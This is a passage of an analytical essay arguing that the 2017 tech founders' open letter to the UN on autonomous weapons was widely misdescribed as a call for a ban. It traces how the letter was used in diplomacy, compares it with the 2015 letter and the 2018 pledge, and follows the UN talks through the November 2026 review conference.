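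The organisers may instead have kept the text mild so that more founders would sign, without waiting for anyone to object. Thousands of researchers signed the 2015 letter even though it demanded a ban, but they signed as individuals. Founders sign with their company's name attached, and have customers and investors to consider. Before August 2017, only Clearpath had formally called for a ban as a company, which suggests that firms were reluctant to do so. Outsiders can't easily tell this explanation from Scharre's, since either would have led to the same text.

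The group of experts had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, which could also explain the letter's wording. Delegates couldn't yet deliver a ban, whereas the founders' requests fit the group's existing agenda. However, the lack of a mandate had not stopped the researchers from asking for a ban in 2015, when states were holding only informal meetings.

Or the vagueness may have been a diplomatic tactic. Walsh had defended similar vagueness in 2015. Asked why the first letter did not define autonomy, he told Communications of the ACM that by not being precise "we leave open room for the bargaining" that comes at the end of negotiations. But he was explaining only the missing definition, and that letter clearly called for a ban.

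In Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018), Scharre later argued that the focus on a treaty had put the UN talks on the wrong footing, because many countries "dig in their heels" as soon as a ban comes up. A letter without the word would be easier for those countries to accept. But if the organisers left it out for that reason, the press release undermined the effort the same day by mentioning a ban.

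Alphr suggested that the letter might have been shorter and had fewer signatories than the 2015 letter because there was little time before the UN's planned meeting. Time pressure is a poor explanation for why it didn't ask for a ban, since the organisers could have copied the sentence asking for one from the 2015 letter.

A simpler possibility is that the founders were mainly protesting about a cancelled meeting, which two of the letter's sentences discuss. Walsh told IEEE Spectrum that the public needed to know the issue had stalled "for the want of a few hundred thousand dollars" and should be angry about it. Founders could sign such a complaint without agreeing on what the talks should produce. This would explain the letter's text, but not why the university announced it as a call for a ban.

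## How has the letter been described and used since?

Some writers kept calling the letter a demand for a ban after the first news reports, even though anyone could read it online within days of its release.

### Later descriptions

The European Commission repeated the claim on CORDIS, its website for research results. *Tech experts call for outright ban on autonomous lethal weapons* reports that tech leaders asked the UN to ban the development as well as the use of these weapons. The article also quotes the end of the letter, including the plea to "find a way", so a careful reader could have seen that the headline didn't match the letter.

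CORDIS distinguishes the 2015 and 2017 letters, but describes the earlier one only as a call on countries to avoid an AI arms race. The Future of Life Institute's own article had attached the demands to the wrong letters in the same way, and the Commission's writer may have worked from it. CORDIS also reports that states had agreed to start formal discussions "on the prohibition of autonomous weapons", but the mandate was to discuss the weapons and did not mention prohibiting them.

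In November 2017 the American political site Hot Air ran an excerpt from a commentary whose writer said the 116 founders had sent the UN a letter "urging such a ban". The writer added that AI researchers from Canada and Australia had now "joined the chorus". Those researchers had asked for a ban, in letters to their prime ministers, but the founders had not asked for one in their letter three months earlier.

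The commentator opposed a ban and used the letter as an example of a call for one. He cited two law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who warn that a ban could stop armies from developing automation that makes force more precise and less harmful to civilians. This is a serious objection to the letters from Canada and Australia, but a much weaker one to the founders' letter, which asks states to protect civilians from the weapons' "misuse" and would be compatible with rules that allow some automation.

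Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) make a subtler mistake in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*. They correctly report that the 2015 letter proposed a ban on offensive weapons and that company heads signed a second letter in 2017. However, they describe the second letter as urging the UN "to resume its work towards a ban", which had stopped for budgetary reasons. The founders did complain about the cancelled meeting, but a ban was not the goal of the UN's work in 2017.

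The article also attributes to both letters the idea that autonomous weapons would be the third revolution in warfare "after gunpowder and the atomic bomb", though only the 2015 letter names the first two revolutions.

Ganascia and colleagues then examine only the 2015 letter and reprint it in an appendix, which was the right choice for an article about the case for a ban. They object that the letter is unclear about what an autonomous weapon is, that it does not show why these weapons would be especially harmful, that its comparisons with earlier weapons are doubtful, and that military leaders were already discussing a ban.

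These objections apply only in part to the founders' letter, though a reader who treated the two letters as one would think they refuted both. The complaint about obscurity applies even more strongly, because the founders do not define the weapons at all. The objection to comparing them with chemical and biological weapons does not apply, because the founders' letter makes no such comparison, and the point about a ban does not apply either.

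### The letter in diplomacy

On 30 August 2017, Mary Wareham told diplomats that the letter supported the 2015 call for a ban. She also used it to press governments about funding. She pointed out that the letter was addressed to the CCW and had received wide media attention, then said she was "dismayed and appalled" that nobody had solved the funding problem. On funding she represented the founders accurately, since they had made the same complaint.

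Wareham (2017), in *Report on Activities*, recounts that Brazil, which had paid no dues since 2010, settled its debt later in the year after the Campaign appealed to it. The GGE could then meet from 13 to 17 November, with 86 countries taking part. The founders' letter may have added to the pressure on Brazil, but Wareham does not say that it did.

Wareham does not mention the letter in her account of the lead-up to the meeting, the debates or the Campaign's own events there. In October, Dutch, Japanese and New Zealand delegates to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had expressed regret about the cancelled session, as the founders had, but the passages of their speeches that she reprints do not refer to the founders. The letter seems to have had little visible influence on the formal talks, though diplomats may well have read it without citing it.

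By November, campaigners also had newer letters that called for a ban. Toby Walsh told an audience at the meeting about two of them, an Australian letter from more than 120 experts and a Canadian one from more than 135. At the same event, Stuart Russell showed *Slaughterbots*, a short Future of Life Institute film about autonomous weapons. According to Wareham, the film generated much of the press coverage of the talks.

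DeepMind, the company of signatory Mustafa Suleyman, gave the GGE a clearer position than the letter had. Speaking on an expert panel, DeepMind's Sean Legassick affirmed the company's "institutional support for a ban". He argued that nobody should deploy a weapon without human control, because war is an unconstrained environment in which unforeseen things happen. His statement is much better evidence of DeepMind's view of a ban than Suleyman's signature on the letter.

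The founders had urged states to "double their efforts" at the November session. Wareham reports that Brazil, Iraq and Uganda came out in favour of a ban during the session, while China, Japan, Latvia, South Korea, Russia and the United States opposed any action at that stage. A few Latin American countries and the Non-Aligned Movement supported a moratorium until states could agree on a fuller ban. The GGE's main decision was to recommend another ten days of talks in 2018 on much the same mandate. Most states were dissatisfied with the draft report's lack of ambition, and even the chair, Amandeep Singh Gill, said he shared the disappointment as an Indian delegate.

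The letter also reached the Dutch parliament, as an attachment to the government's papers. The attached copy, the early version of the Future of Life Institute's open letter, contains the full text and the names of four founders of Dutch companies. Members of parliament could therefore read the letter itself as well as the foreign minister's reply. Because the minister had read the letter as a general appeal, he could answer it with existing policy rather than having to defend the government against a demand for a ban.

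### The 2018 pledge

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute also published the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge. Its signers agree that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine". They call on governments to create "strong international norms, regulations and laws against lethal autonomous weapons". They also promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons.

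The pledge's request to governments is firmer than anything in the 2017 letter. "Laws against" a weapon sounds close to a ban, although norms and regulations could be weaker, and the pledge, like the letter, does not use the word "ban". The promise is the larger change, because in 2017 the founders offered governments technical advice and asked them to act but did not say what their own companies would refuse to build.

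Elon Musk, Suleyman, Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis signed both the founders' letter and the pledge, though Hassabis joined the letter after its release. DeepMind and Clearpath Robotics signed the pledge as organisations, committing the companies as well as their founders. Other founders had to decide for themselves whether to sign, so a signature on the 2017 letter does not show that the person also took the pledge.

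| Document | What it asks of governments | What its signers undertake |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 letter | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Nothing |
| 2017 letter | Means of preventing an arms race, protecting civilians from misuse and avoiding instability | An offer of technical advice |
| 2018 pledge | Strong norms, regulations and laws against lethal autonomous weapons | To take no part in developing, making, trading or using them, and not to support this |

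### What the wrong description changes

Calling the 2017 letter a demand for a ban attributes to more than 100 companies a joint position they did not take. Only a few firms, such as Clearpath, GoodAI and DeepMind, are known to have backed a ban in their own names. At the November meeting, two experts argued that states could work with industry to verify a ban, much as they do for the chemical weapons ban. A diplomat who believed the headlines might have assumed that much of the robotics industry had already agreed to help.

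Wrongly describing the letter as a call for a ban also makes it easy to accuse signatories of hypocrisy, though the letter doesn't support the charge. Musk is the obvious example. In autumn 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, enlisted him for Project Meridian, a 120-day Pentagon study of future warfare. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich are also taking part. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Elon Musk joins Pentagon project to study the future of warfare* (2026), they are to examine how new technologies could change war and propose concepts to the Pentagon.

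McQue and Bowman (2026), in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, report for the American broadcaster NPR that SpaceX and Anduril could benefit from the study's recommendations on autonomous weapons. This conflict-of-interest concern would exist even if Musk had never signed the letter.

In the founders' letter, Musk and the others asked states to find ways of preventing an arms race and protecting civilians. A person can want that and still advise one country's military, and a study of future warfare could even recommend limits. The letter would not support a critic who went further and said that Musk demanded a ban on killer robots in 2017 and now helps the Pentagon plan for them.

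The letter doesn't clear Musk entirely, though. The New Voice of Ukraine reports that a main goal of the Pentagon's new strategy is large-scale American production of cheap unmanned systems. If Musk's advice served that goal, critics could fairly ask how it fits with his appeal to prevent an arms race. They would still have to show that the systems are lethal autonomous weapons. "Unmanned" means only that nobody is on board, and a person usually steers the small attack drones that Ukraine builds by the million.

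The 2015 letter is a better basis for the charge, because its signatories did ask for a limited ban. If Musk helped to develop weapons that it covered, he would be working on something he had once wanted outlawed. Even so, people can change their minds about what the law should be, and signing a call for a ban does not commit them to avoiding such work themselves.

The pledge is such a promise, and it covers support as well as participation, so Musk could break it by advising on how to develop or use lethal autonomous weapons, even if SpaceX never built one. Whether he has broken it depends on what he recommends and how much control people would keep over the weapons. The Pentagon expects the study's findings in early 2027. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command at about the same time, but The New Voice of Ukraine describes it as a separate project and does not name Musk as part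 of it.

### The UN talks after the November 2026 conference

The CCW, to which the founders appealed, still has no rules on autonomous weapons. The GGE finished a three-year round of work on 4 September 2026, when it adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. States then took up the subject at the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November.

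A clear majority there backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates weakened it during the last night. At about 2 a.m. the text still called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold, who writes in support of a treaty, mainly blames Russia, which reportedly objected to both phrases.

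The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed the change of verb in Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots* (2026), saying that some countries, which he did not name, had refused "negotiate" but accepted "elaborate". The work is due to take two years, and a single state can still block a binding result.

Governments are discussing both a ban and regulation. Thöni said that the coming talks would have to establish which weapons states can prohibit under the laws of war and which they can only regulate. Many governments favour outlawing autonomous weapons that cannot comply with existing law and setting limits on the others. Removing "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate did not rule out either, but it left supporters of a treaty without an agreed starting point.

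The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a significant step forward, but the Red Cross regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026). Løvold reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result "an empty agreement".

Some reporting of the conference again turned a broader request into a ban. Midway through the week, the Campaign counted the states in favour of an "instrument", in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Swissinfo reported that nearly 100 countries wanted negotiations on "a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons" (the opening of the report appears in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Some of those countries do want such a ban, but a binding instrument could also ban certain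 autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, or contain no ban at all.
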